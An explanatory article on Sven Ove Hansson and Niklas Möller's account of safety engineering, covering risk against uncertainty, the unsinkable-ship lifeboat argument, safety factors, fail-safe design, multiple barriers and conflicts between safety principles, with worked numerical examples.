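# Sven Ove Hansson and Niklas Möller on the principles of safety engineering

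## Why safety means more than a low probability of harm

Safety engineers try to prevent accidents and to limit the harm from those that occur. They rely on many general rules, called safety principles, such as "use multiple barriers". Since the early 2000s, the Swedish philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Niklas Möller have asked what these rules have in common and why they work. Their answer starts from the concept of safety. Many risk analysts treat a system as safe when serious harm is improbable. Hansson and Möller think this overlooks the possibility that the probability is unknown or miscalculated, which engineers have long guarded against.

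Hansson came to philosophy through medicine and politics. According to Hansson (2016), *CV for Sven Ove Hansson*, he worked in toxicology at a factory workers' union, ran a government committee on hazardous chemicals, spent eleven years on Sweden's board for spent nuclear fuel and earned two doctorates in philosophy. He became professor of philosophy at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH) in 2000, and KTH still listed him as an editor of the philosophy journal *Theoria* in March 2026. Möller first took a degree in engineering physics, then wrote his doctorate under Hansson, and has been professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University since 2019, according to his university profile, *Niklas Möller*. The two published "Safety is more than the antonym of risk" with Martin Peterson in 2006. Their 2008 paper, "Principles of engineering safety", sorts 24 safety principles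 into four groups, and in 2018 they edited the *Handbook of Safety Principles* with Jan-Erik Holmberg and Carl Rollenhagen.

### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" and "uncertainty" more narrowly than most people do. In a decision under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker does not know them, or knows them too imprecisely. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) contrasts a gambler at a fair roulette wheel, who can work out the chance of each number and so decides under risk, with someone choosing between two dinner parties, who decides under uncertainty.

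Uncertainty also covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) gives the example of an explorer entering an untouched jungle. The explorer knows about the tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack. The jungle may also contain dangerous species that no one has described, and the explorer can't even guess at the chance of being harmed by those.

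Cases of pure risk, in which the probabilities are known, are rare. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022), Hansson limits the clear cases to idealised dice and coins. An engineer who treats a failure rate as known is therefore simplifying. This is usually harmless for a component with a long service record, but much less so for a new type of component, where the "rate" is an expert's estimate.

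Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) depends on this simplification. Analysts trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the estimates into a probability of the accident. They often then calculate the expected harm, which is the sum of each accident's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose an operation has a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of another that kills one. The expected harm is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths. Since an influential American reactor study of 1975, many technical fields have used "risk" to mean expected harm.

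Hansson regards such analysis as a good way to find the weak points of a complex system, but he doubts the overall probabilities it produces. No method can identify every chain of events that ends in a reactor accident, and combining the probabilities of separate failures can be misleading. If each of two safety valves has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail is 1 in 250,000, but only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew can ruin both valves. People also change their behavior in response to a design. Drivers whose cars have better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later, and engineers cannot put a meaningful probability on such reactions before the new design is in use. Hansson calls ignoring these difficulties the "tuxedo syndrome", because the analyst is like someone who enters a jungle dressed for a casino,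 where the odds are known.

### The 2006 definition of safety

Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argued that because every evaluation of risk is an estimate, a concept of safety must account for what the estimator does not know. He therefore rejected the definition of safety as just the opposite of expected harm. He concluded that a strictly objective concept of safety is impossible, and proposed an intersubjective one as the nearest substitute.

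Möller, Hansson and Peterson built on this in their 2006 paper. They considered four possible dimensions of safety and kept three: the severity of the harm, its probability, and epistemic uncertainty (how unsure people are of their own knowledge of the situation). They left out the fourth, control. Other things being equal, a system is less safe if the harm would be worse, if the harm is more probable, or if the estimates rest on poorer knowledge.

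Möller uses an example to separate the third dimension from the second. A traveller comes to an old wooden bridge in the jungle, and local villagers estimate the chance that a bridge of this type will break at less than 1 in 10,000. At another bridge, a team of scientists carefully inspects the structure and estimates the chance at 1 in 5,000. The second estimate is higher, but a sensible traveller might well feel safer on the second bridge, and Möller thinks this preference is reasonable.

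The definition of safety leaves out control because more control does not reliably bring more safety, even though most people would rather fly in an aircraft whose autopilot the crew can switch off. A nuclear plant that runs almost automatically is safer than one that needs frequent decisions from badly trained staff, although it gives people less control. Even excellent staff may be too slow for adjustments that a machine makes easily. When control does improve safety, it does so by making an accident less probable or less severe, and the definition already includes both probability and severity.

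The definition does not specify how to weigh its three dimensions against each other, such as how much extra probability of harm the traveller should accept in return for a proper inspection. One can express poor knowledge of a probability as an interval, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", or by grading each candidate probability by its reliability, but decision theorists have not agreed on a measure. The three dimensions therefore rank two designs clearly only when one is at least as good as the other on all of them. Otherwise, the ranking is a matter of judgement.

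### The unsinkable ship

Hansson's *Safe Design* centres on a choice of this kind. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because those responsible believed that the ship could not sink. Hansson asks the reader to imagine that a shipbuilder now produces a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable.

1. A PRA shows that the probability of sinking is incredibly low.
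2. A risk-benefit analysis that starts from this probability puts the cost of lifeboats above 1,000 million dollars per life saved. The same money would save more lives elsewhere.
3. The calculations may be wrong.
4. If they are wrong and the ship has no lifeboats, the outcome may be disastrous.
5. So a good engineer keeps the lifeboats, in spite of the analysis.

Hansson grants the first two steps for the sake of argument, and the third is hard to deny. The argument is weakest in the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Any calculation may be wrong, so the same reasoning would seem to justify a second set of lifeboats, or a rescue vessel that follows the ship across the ocean.

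Hansson had already addressed this problem in general terms. Nobody can act on every imaginable danger, and trying to do so has drawbacks. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth and end life. If scientists had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments, they would not have learned that polywater does not exist. Hansson therefore offers four informal tests for when unknown dangers deserve weight. He asks whether one option carries more uncertainty than the other, whether the thing is new, whether its effects are unlimited in space or time, and whether it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, whose balance may be impossible to restore. An unsinkable ship without lifeboats clearly meets the first two tests. But Hansson meant the tests to support intuitive judgement, and an engineer cannot use them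 to work out how many lifeboats are enough.

### Giving the error a probability

A probabilist has a different reply to the shipbuilder: if the analysis may be wrong, put a number on that too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the method for global catastrophes, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. A report that puts a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, they point out, gives its probability only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Applied to the ship, their formula is:

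P(sinks) = P(sinks | analysis sound) × P(analysis sound) + P(sinks | analysis flawed) × P(analysis flawed)

Here is an example with invented numbers. If the analysis is right, the ship sinks with probability 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and in that case the ship sinks with probability 1 in 100. The first case adds about 0.000000001 to the overall probability of sinking and the second adds 0.00001, so the total is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. This is about 10,000 times the original probability, so the cost per life saved falls by the same factor, from 1,000 million dollars to about 100,000 dollars, which makes the lifeboats look like good value.

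The result is sensitive to the guesses, which are all invented here:

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Chance of sinking if it is wrong | Total chance of sinking | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | not applicable | 1 in a billion | 1,000 million dollars |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 dollars |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 million dollars |
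| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91 million | about 91 million dollars |

The reply supports Hansson's conclusion that the engineer is right to keep the boats, but not the lesson he draws from it. On this view, the analyst's mistake was to leave a term out of the calculation, and a low probability of harm would have been a perfectly good guide to safety if someone had calculated it properly.

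Two years before the formula appeared, Hansson had argued that such numbers are seldom meaningful. He sees the possibility of error in a calculation as an uncertainty that engineers cannot turn into a probability and include in the calculation. He finds it difficult to see how a calculation could accurately correct for its own possible errors.

An argument cannot fully allow for its own flaws, as Ord and colleagues agree, because that would take a further argument at a higher level. But a reviewer outside the analysis can still consider how often work of that kind fails. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the best ones, and hospital studies that suggest wrong doses in 1 to 2% of cases. Hansson himself makes an arithmetic error in his passage on the two safety valves,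 where he multiplies 1/500 by 1/500 and gives 1/25,000, which is ten times too high.

The probability that the ship sinks if the analysis is flawed is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the flaw is, and by assumption nobody has found it. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is "generally even more difficult to evaluate", and in their own example they suppose a value. They maintain that crude estimates are still enough to change how one looks at a very small probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster with the dangers of AI, makes a stronger claim for rough numbers. It observes that the probabilities in risk management are commonly imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also one of the options. The naval engineer is in that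 position, because the ship will sail either with or without lifeboats.

An older disagreement about rational belief underlies this. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the Bayesian ideal, on which a rational person assigns a definite probability to every statement about the world and fully believes only truths of logic. Real people settle many questions and treat the answers as true, which keeps their picture of the world simple enough to use. An engineer who accepts a PRA does the same, and the lifeboats protect passengers if the engineer settled the question too soon.

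How much this matters in practice depends on the case. Suppose a shipping line will pay up to 10 million dollars to save a life. With the figures above, lifeboats are worth carrying once the chance of sinking exceeds 1 in 10 million. An engineer who suspects a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would have to be very confident that even a flawed design almost never sinks before leaving them off. A crude estimate settles this case, and Ord and colleagues have the stronger argument. But the invented figures also imply that lifeboats cost only one dollar for each person they would save. At a more realistic 1,000 dollars, the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000. Reasonable guesses about hidden flaws fall on both sides of it, so the formula's answer depends on which guess the engineer uses. A strict probabilist will go with the best guess. Hansson will keep the lifeboats, because carrying them unnecessarily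 only wastes money, while wrongly leaving them off drowns everyone on board. Here his view of safety departs from expected harm, and the formula alone is not enough to refute it.

### Is the disagreement about words?

In *Safety is the antonym of risk for some perspectives of risk* (2009), the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven objected to the 2006 paper. He accepted that safety is more than the opposite of risk if "risk" means expected harm. But he argued that analysts can also define risk by the possible consequences and the uncertainty about them. Under that definition, poor knowledge increases the risk, so safety is the antonym of risk.

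Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides reject expected harm as a full account of safety, and both think uncertainty matters. Aven includes it in "risk", while Möller, Hansson and Peterson include it in "safety". Möller has since granted that treating safety as the antonym of risk is more plausible if risk is defined more broadly. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) found that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, because "risk" and "safety" are both widely used in several different senses.

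The choice of words still matters because the narrow sense of "risk" is entrenched. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes expected harm as the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. A manager who reads in their reports that the risk is low will naturally conclude that the plant is safe. Aven's definition would prevent that inference if analysts adopted it. Until they do, the 2006 paper's warning applies to their reports.

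A new definition also doesn't settle what "uncertainty" is. In a 2003 book, Aven had used probability as the only way to express it. If that is right, uncertainty about the ship is just one more probability, and the argument over the lifeboats remains unresolved.

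## Inherent safety, safety factors, fail-safe design and multiple barriers

If safety depends on uncertainty as well as on probability and severity, the rules engineers already follow should reflect that. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) reviewed the engineering literature with this in mind. They divided safety principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

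A steam boiler can illustrate all four. Heating a building with low-pressure warm water is inherently safe design, because there is no high-pressure steam that could explode. An owner who needs steam can buy a boiler with walls much thicker than the working pressure requires (a safety reserve), fit a valve that releases steam when the pressure gets too high (safe fail), and train the operators and inspect the boiler every year (procedural safeguards). Only inherently safe design removes the hazard. Thick walls make a failure less likely, the valve makes it less harmful, and training and inspection rely on people rather than the design.

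### Inherently safe design

Hansson reports that engineers would rather replace a flammable material with a fireproof one than store it and keep it cool. For similar reasons, they would rather run a chemical reaction at low temperature and pressure than at high temperature and pressure in a vessel built to withstand them. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), which summarises the four groups, gives the example of an airship, whose builder can either add equipment that keeps the hydrogen from igniting or avoid using hydrogen.

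This preference makes sense even when the calculated probabilities are equal, because removing a hazard reduces uncertainty as well as risk. Suppose a PRA gives the cooled store and the fireproof store the same tiny probability of a fire. The analyst calculated the figure for the cooled store from a list of ways cooling could fail, such as a power cut, a broken pump or a leak. Anything missing from the list, such as sabotage or a lorry crashing into the pump house, makes the figure too low. The figure for the fireproof store depends much less on such a list, because the material will not burn even without cooling.

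In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that was supposed to keep the chemical cool. But methyl isocyanate was only an intermediate used to make the final product, and the plant did not have to store tens of tonnes of it. Smaller stocks would have limited the disaster whatever went wrong with the equipment. Chemical engineers often speak of "inherently safer" rather than "inherently safe" plants because they can usually reduce a hazard even where they cannot remove it.

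A replacement can also introduce a hazard that nobody knows about. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because the earlier coolants were toxic or flammable, and chemists discovered only in the 1970s that CFCs threaten the ozone layer. The switch had reduced a known risk but increased the uncertainty. Removing a hazard is most clearly an improvement when nothing replaces it, or when engineers know the replacement well.

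### Safety reserves

If engineers expect a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes and build it to carry 200, it has a safety factor of 2 (200 ÷ 100) and a safety margin of 100 tonnes (200 − 100). Either number works for a bridge. Air traffic controllers need a margin, so they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. A safety factor wouldn't work because two aircraft collide when the distance between them is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero.

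One structure can have several safety factors, each for a different way of failing. An engineer may use one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, which is damage from repeated loads. According to the standard accounts that Hansson cites, safety factors in structural engineering have to make up for five things:

1. loads higher than the engineer foresaw
2. materials worse than the engineer foresaw
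3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for instance in the design

Loads and materials vary, and engineers can often measure the variation and describe it with probabilities. Imperfect theories, unknown ways of failing and human error are much harder to treat this way; testing steel samples, for example, can't show how likely it is that the engineer has overlooked something.

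Human error is also a major cause of failure. Van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues (2021) survey eight engineering fields in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* and report that several studies found errors in design and construction to be the main causes of collapses. They attribute about half of structural failures to errors in design and engineering. A calculation that covers only the variation in loads and materials leaves out all of these errors.

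A safety factor reduces both risk and uncertainty, but it has limits. A factor of 2 covers an underestimated load only if the true load is less than twice the estimate, so it would not cover an estimate that is ten times too low because of a misplaced decimal point. Extra strength may also be the wrong remedy. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State broke up in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, much weaker than the winds its designers had allowed for. They had considered how hard the wind would push on the bridge, but not that a steady wind could make the deck twist back and forth.

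#### Why the probabilities are hard to calculate

Even variation in loads and materials is difficult to turn into a probability of failure. Structures tend to fail when a beam is unusually weak and its load unusually heavy, and engineers have few measurements of such extremes. Hansson points out that the data on a material often fit two standard probability curves, the gamma and the lognormal, equally well. Structural engineers call this problem "distribution arbitrariness".

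Here is an example with invented numbers. A material has an average strength of 100 units, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread around the average) of 20 units. The table gives the probability that a piece is weaker than a certain level:

| Strength below | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 3 |
| 50 units | about 1 in 840 | about 1 in 3,000 |
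| 40 units | about 1 in 21,000 | about 1 in 340,000 |

The lognormal and gamma curves nearly coincide for pieces of ordinary strength, so tests on a few dozen pieces would rarely distinguish them. But if the load is 40 units and the building code allows a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the material passes on the lognormal curve and fails on the gamma curve. An engineer who instead applies a safety factor of 2.5 to the average strength also arrives at a maximum load of 40 units, without choosing a curve. The structure is no stronger as a result, but the engineer avoids relying on a precise failure probability that the data cannot support.

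#### Safety factors or PRA?

Some engineers see the safety factor as a stopgap. Hansson quotes T. L. Zhu, who wrote in 1993 about composite materials for aircraft. Zhu thought it much more reasonable in theory to design by calculated reliability but, because statistics on materials and loads were lacking, expected safety factors to dominate "for a period". Better statistics would help an engineer choose between the gamma and lognormal curves, but they would help much less if the theory used to interpret those statistics were mistaken.

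Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that engineers need both methods. PRA is particularly useful for deciding which dangers to tackle first and for estimating how effective a safety measure is. In most applications, however, uncertainties prevent it from giving an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability engineers cannot meaningfully estimate.

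Doorn and Hansson also observed that PRA was increasingly replacing safety factors. The change is far from complete, judging by Google Scholar searches that van Gelder and colleagues ran ten years later. For construction engineering, they found about 15,100 hits for design based on safety factors and 2,510 for probabilistic design. The gap was even wider in aerospace and chemical engineering. Search hits are a crude measure of what people build, since they count what people write about.

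The main difficulty with safety factors is choosing their size. If nobody can say how probable a failure is, it is unclear why a factor of 2 should be right instead of 3 or 10. In the early 1820s, one British engine maker recommended testing steam engines at two or three times the working pressure, while another recommended fifty times.

Engineers have since written agreed safety factors into their standards, and they can check those factors against experience. If thousands of bridges with the same safety factor have stood for decades, some must have had design mistakes or relied on imperfect theories, so their record is evidence that the factor protects against these flaws as well as heavy loads. A calculation for a single bridge cannot easily account for all of these. But the record is also evidence of how often bridges fail, so a probabilist can fairly reply that the factor is acceptable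 because it has kept the failure rate low. And the record offers little guidance for a new type of structure, where the uncertainty is greatest.

### Safe fail

Safe fail starts from the assumption that something will go wrong despite the reserves. Varshney and Alemzadeh define it as the property that a system "remains safe when it fails in its intended operation", and give the electrical fuse as an example. Hansson's examples are the safety valve on a steam boiler and the dead man's handle on a train, which stops the train if the driver falls asleep and lets go. Hansson calls this negative feedback, meaning that the dangerous change itself triggers the response that counteracts it.

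Negative feedback reduces uncertainty because the designer has to foresee only the symptom of a failure, not its cause. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure whether the cause is a careless stoker, a faulty gauge or something no engineer has thought of. But the valve doesn't help if corrosion makes the boiler crack at normal pressure, and a simple dead man's handle may not work if the driver collapses on top of it.

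People can also defeat the device. Operators of early steam engines often tied the safety valve down or loaded it with weights to raise the working pressure, and some of the boilers exploded. Engine makers responded by fitting a second valve that the operators could not reach, sometimes inside a locked box.

In some safe-fail designs, the system keeps working when a part fails. All crucial systems in an aircraft have backups, sometimes three or four, so that a single fault should never cause a crash. Van Gelder and colleagues put this kind of design in a separate category, fault-tolerant design. In other safe-fail designs, the whole system stops without doing harm, as a train does when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle.

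Stopping is a good response only if the stopped system is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying. A train can usually stop, but if it catches fire in a tunnel, the passengers may be safer staying on the move until the train reaches the open air. Hansson counts automatic shutdown among the nuclear industry's most important safety measures, but a reactor's fuel continues to give off heat long after shutdown. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, but three of them later melted down because their cooling systems had lost power.

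### Procedural safeguards

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the technical design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Hansson also mentions maintenance and incident reporting as generally important safety practices. Training and maintenance mainly reduce the probability of failures that engineers know about. Audits and incident reports can also reduce uncertainty, because they sometimes reveal faults that nobody predicted.

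These measures are easy to neglect, since people skip inspections and stop noticing warning signs, but the technical measures depend on them. For example, a safety valve that nobody inspects may rust shut and fail to release excess pressure from a boiler.

### Multiple barriers

Hansson's 2006 list of design principles had a separate entry for multiple independent safety barriers. The 2008 paper does not include them as one of its four groups, and the *Handbook of Safety Principles* places them under safety reserves, together with safety factors and margins. This classification fits a second wall or a spare pump, which provides protection beyond what expected conditions require. However, a chain of barriers can combine measures from all four groups. Typically, the early barriers prevent an accident, later ones limit its consequences, and rescue services come last.

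The Swedish plan for spent nuclear fuel is one of Hansson's main examples. The nuclear industry intends to seal the waste in copper canisters that can resist all foreseeable stresses. A layer of bentonite clay around each canister protects it against small movements of the rock and would filter any radioactive material that escaped. The canisters and clay will lie deep underground, in rock that the planners chose because it would carry very little leaked material to the surface.

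Hansson writes that the repository would not need all these barriers by the usual standards of PRA. He would keep them, like the lifeboats, because the calculations may have missed something. If the copper fails in a way they did not predict, the clay may still hold the waste. He adds that the extra barriers may be a response to public opposition, although he doubts that they necessarily make people feel safer.

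The *Titanic* had several barriers as well. Its double-bottomed hull had sixteen compartments that were supposed to be watertight, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Hansson concludes from the disaster that better early barriers, such as the compartments, do not justify weaker later ones, such as the lifeboats. The compartments could also fail together. They protected the ship well against a single hole, but the iceberg scraped along its side and opened more than four of them. Lifeboats do not depend on the hull staying watertight, and enough of them could have saved many of the roughly 1,500 people who died.

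A chain of barriers works well only if each barrier can do the job without the others and if they do not all fail for the same reason. An invented example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose that a plant has three barriers and that each fails 1 time in 100 when an accident begins. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 million.

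Now add a common cause, such as a fire, that disables all three barriers 1 time in 1,000. The probability that all three fail becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. The accident is now about a thousand times likelier than before, although each barrier is almost as reliable as it was. Other arrangements give these results, with each barrier again failing 1 time in 100 for reasons of its own:

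| Barriers | Probability that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three, fully independent | 1 in 1 million |
| Three, all vulnerable to the fire | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Four, all vulnerable to the fire | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Three vulnerable to the fire and one immune to it | about 1 in 100,000 |

If a fire can disable all three barriers, adding a fourth of the same kind makes the plant almost no safer, while adding one that can survive the fire makes it about a hundred times safer. Even two fully independent barriers are better than four that the same fire can disable.

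Engineers at real plants seldom know the probability of the common cause. Careless maintenance could ruin both of Hansson's safety valves, and so could the breakdown of another component that exposes them to high temperatures. Hansson thinks it is impossible in practice to identify all such connections and work out their effects. An analyst who misses the fire will report a 1 in 1 million chance that all three barriers fail, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000.

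Multiple barriers protect well against an unknown flaw in one barrier, such as a defect in the copper around the nuclear waste, but poorly against an unknown flaw that all of them share. Engineers can reduce the danger of a shared flaw without identifying it, by using barriers that work in different ways and by placing them far apart. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the reactors' normal electricity supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup diesel generators, many of which stood in basements. Generators on higher ground could have kept the cooling systems running.

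## How safety principles overlap and conflict

An engineer who applies several of these principles to one design may find that two of them amount to the same advice or conflict. The *Handbook of Safety Principles* was meant to clarify these relationships. Its 32 chapters fall into five parts: safety reserves, information and control, demonstrability, optimization, and organizational principles and practices. The four editors asked the chapter authors to compare each principle with others, admit its weaknesses and report any evidence that it works.

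In their introduction, the editors describe a field in which people agree on little and sometimes follow fashion. Promoters of a principle such as safety culture or integrated risk management often define it so broadly that it covers all safety work. The editors point out that at most one of these promoters can be right, since only one principle can stand above all the others.

### One idea under several names

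Chemical engineers use the term "inherent safety" for what the nuclear industry calls "passive safety", health workers call "primary prevention" and many industries that use chemicals call "the substitution principle". The editors leave open whether these are all one principle.

Inherent safety overlaps only partly with substitution. Hansson (2022), in *Zero Visions and Other Safety Principles*, traces the modern idea of inherent safety to the British chemist Trevor Kletz, who developed it after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. Chemical engineers now recognise four ways to achieve it: use less of a hazardous material, replace it, use it in a milder form, or simplify the plant. Substitution is only one of these. Keeping smaller stocks at Bhopal, for example, would have made the plant inherently safer without any substitution. Passive safety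 also differs from inherent safety. A reactor that stays cool enough after all its pumps stop still contains its radioactive fuel, so it is closer to what the 2008 paper calls safe fail.

When safety principles overlap, citing several of them can make a case look stronger than it is. For example, an engineer who cites inherent safety, substitution and primary prevention in favour of a fireproof material has given the same reason three times.

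### Four tasks of safety management

To compare principles that have less in common, the editors ask which task each one helps with. They list four tasks, which they call metaprinciples:

1. Inventorize: identify and assess safety problems.
2. Capacitate: find out how well the system can deal with problems, and improve that capacity.
3. Prioritize: decide which improvements matter most.
4. Integrate: make the whole effort coherent.

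Experience feedback, which means learning from past accidents and near misses, mainly serves the first task. A chemical company that investigates every leak will learn a lot about how its valves fail, but much less about how the plant would cope with a failure it has never had. The company also can't tell from the investigations alone which of ten faulty valves to replace first.

Cost-benefit optimization can rank the ten valves only after someone has found them. It is also a poor guide to general preparedness, because an analyst can't put a value on a well-trained fire crew's help in emergencies that nobody has thought of. The editors conclude that neither principle can guide safety work alone.

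The 2008 grouping doesn't reveal this kind of gap, because a plant could have measures from all four groups and still have no method for deciding which to improve next. But assigning a principle to one of the four tasks is a matter of judgement, and the editors claim only that they found the list useful.

### When principles conflict

Some safety principles contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both must give up or rewrite one to be consistent. Others conflict only when people apply them to a particular case, and people can resolve these conflicts by deciding what to do in that case.

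Some conflicts are not easy to classify. The editors mention the clash between cost-benefit optimization and ALARA, the rule in radiation protection that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Suppose a shield costs 50,000 euros and would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths. At 3 million euros per life, the benefit is worth 30,000 euros, so a cost-benefit analyst rejects the shield. On a strict reading of ALARA, the plant should install it if it can. But in 1981 two leading radiation experts, Bo Lindell and Dan Beninson, argued that a dose reduction is reasonable only below a certain cost per unit of dose, which would make the two principles agree.

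Britain's Health and Safety Executive has weakened ALARA in another way, by tentatively limiting it to activities with a yearly risk of death between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Below that range, a plant need not install a 1,000-euro shield with a benefit of 3,000 euros, although a cost-benefit analyst would approve it. Hansson warns that managers can hide such conflicts by calling a costly measure "unreasonable" instead of admitting that they have traded safety for money.

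Conflicts between applications of safety principles come in three types. In one type, a principle conflicts with itself. The substitution principle, for example, favours both less toxic and less flammable substances, and an engineer may have to choose between the two. Among common refrigerants, ammonia is toxic but hard to ignite, while propane is highly flammable but barely toxic. The principle doesn't settle the choice, which depends on things like how many people work nearby and how well the building is ventilated.

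Two different principles can also conflict. Fixed protocols protect staff from their own mistakes under pressure, but staff need room for initiative in situations the protocol's writers did not foresee. When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, many workers died in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for instructions, while most of the survivors had found their own way off. But initiative can also be dangerous, as when operators of early steam engines tied down the safety valves.

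The third type is a clash between safety and some other aim, usually low cost.

#### Extra barriers or a simpler system?

In another of the editors' examples, which bears directly on Hansson's case for multiple barriers, an extra barrier adds protection but also makes the system more complex and harder to manage in an emergency. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after pieces of metal lining that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

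Here is an example with invented numbers. Take independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 100, so that adding a third should cut the chance of total failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million. But suppose that the additional alarms and controls confuse the operators so badly that they disable all three barriers 1 time in 5,000. The probability that all three fail is then

0.0002 + 0.9998 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0002,

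or about 1 in 5,000, which is twice as high as with two barriers. The third barrier is an improvement only if it causes such confusion less than about 1 time in 10,100.

No engineer could measure so small a probability in advance. Hansson wants extra barriers to guard against dangers that nobody has foreseen, but the complexity they add creates more such dangers. Uncertainty is therefore a reason both for and against adding barriers, and it favours those that barely interact with the rest of the system. These include lifeboats, which hang unused until the ship is in trouble, but not automatic systems that can override the crew.

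### Safety against cost

The editors also offer guidance on when people may break a safety principle, and this guidance puts safety ahead of cost. That is hard to reconcile with their decision to count cost-benefit optimization as a safety principle. A manager who rejects the 50,000-euro shield to save money follows that principle but breaks the strict version of ALARA. If the guidance forbids this, cost-benefit optimization can never justify breaking another safety principle, and it may seem to serve no purpose.

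The metaprinciples suggest that a manager can use costs to decide which measures come first, but not to reject any measure permanently. Hansson defends a similar distinction by imagining a country with many unguarded railway crossings in remote areas. Gates would save several lives a year but cost far too much. A cost-benefit analyst would conclude that the gates are not worth having. Under Vision Zero, the Swedish policy that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads, they are worth having but have to wait, which gives engineers a reason to develop cheaper ones. Hansson therefore thinks that safety managers should make more use of cost-effectiveness analysis, which can rank measures by their cost per life saved without implying that any of them is worthless.

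This answer has limits. For the people who die at the crossings in the meantime, a postponed gate is no better than a rejected one. Many principles also have no natural stopping point. A bridge with a safety factor of 10 is stronger than one with a factor of 2, and cost is a major reason engineers don't build every bridge that way.

The guidance to put safety above cost makes most sense once someone has set the level of protection. If a committee has chosen a safety factor of 2 for a bridge, a contractor should not reduce it to 1.8 to save steel, even though the committee considered the price of steel when it chose 2. The case is harder if the contractor would spend the savings on guard rails that prevent more deaths than the stronger bridge would. The choice is then between two safety measures, and the guidance does not show which is better.

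### Two other classifications

In 2014, three engineers proposed five safety principles for use in every industry: fail-safe design, safety margins, un-graduated response, defence in depth and observability in depth. They placed inherently safe design under un-graduated response. That term seems to mean responding to a hazard with full force from the start instead of escalating as the danger grows, and the most complete response is to remove the hazard.

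The engineers related each principle to the sequence of events that leads to an accident and to the probability that the sequence continues. This shows *when* a measure acts, which the 2008 grouping does not. However, an analyst who describes every principle by its effect on probabilities can easily overlook dangers whose probability nobody knows.

Observability in depth, the most useful addition, means that operators should be able to see hazardous conditions developing, including the loss of a barrier. Multiple barriers can hide such a loss because the plant runs normally as long as one of them works. If three independent barriers each fail 1 time in 100 and one has broken unnoticed, an accident is a hundred times more likely to get past all three. The 2008 grouping treats inspection as one procedural safeguard among many, so it is easy to miss that multiple barriers depend on it.

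Hansson has since sorted the principles by purpose. Aspiration principles, such as Vision Zero, ALARA and cost-benefit analysis, concern how much safety to aim for. Error tolerance principles, which include inherent safety, fail-safe design, safety factors and multiple barriers, concern how to keep the consequences of failures small. Evidence evaluation principles concern what to do when the evidence of a danger is uncertain. The best known is the precautionary principle, which allows people to act against a danger before they have full proof of it.

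The 2008 groups all concern means of protection, so they leave out two of Hansson's three questions. He illustrates the question about evidence with two chemicals that would leak into water. Researchers have tested substance A thoroughly and found it weakly toxic to aquatic life. Substance B passed the standard tests, but some researchers suspect that it harms other species, and it is known to persist and to build up in living things. An analyst who counts only risks with a meaningful probability will report a risk for A and none for B, while one who applies the precautionary principle will focus on B.

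The newer division also has a gap. Its error tolerance group covers roughly the three technical groups of 2008, but training and audits don't clearly belong in any of its groups.

| Classification | Basis for sorting | Place of inherently safe design |
|---|---|---|
| Möller and Hansson, 2008 | kind of protection | a group of its own |
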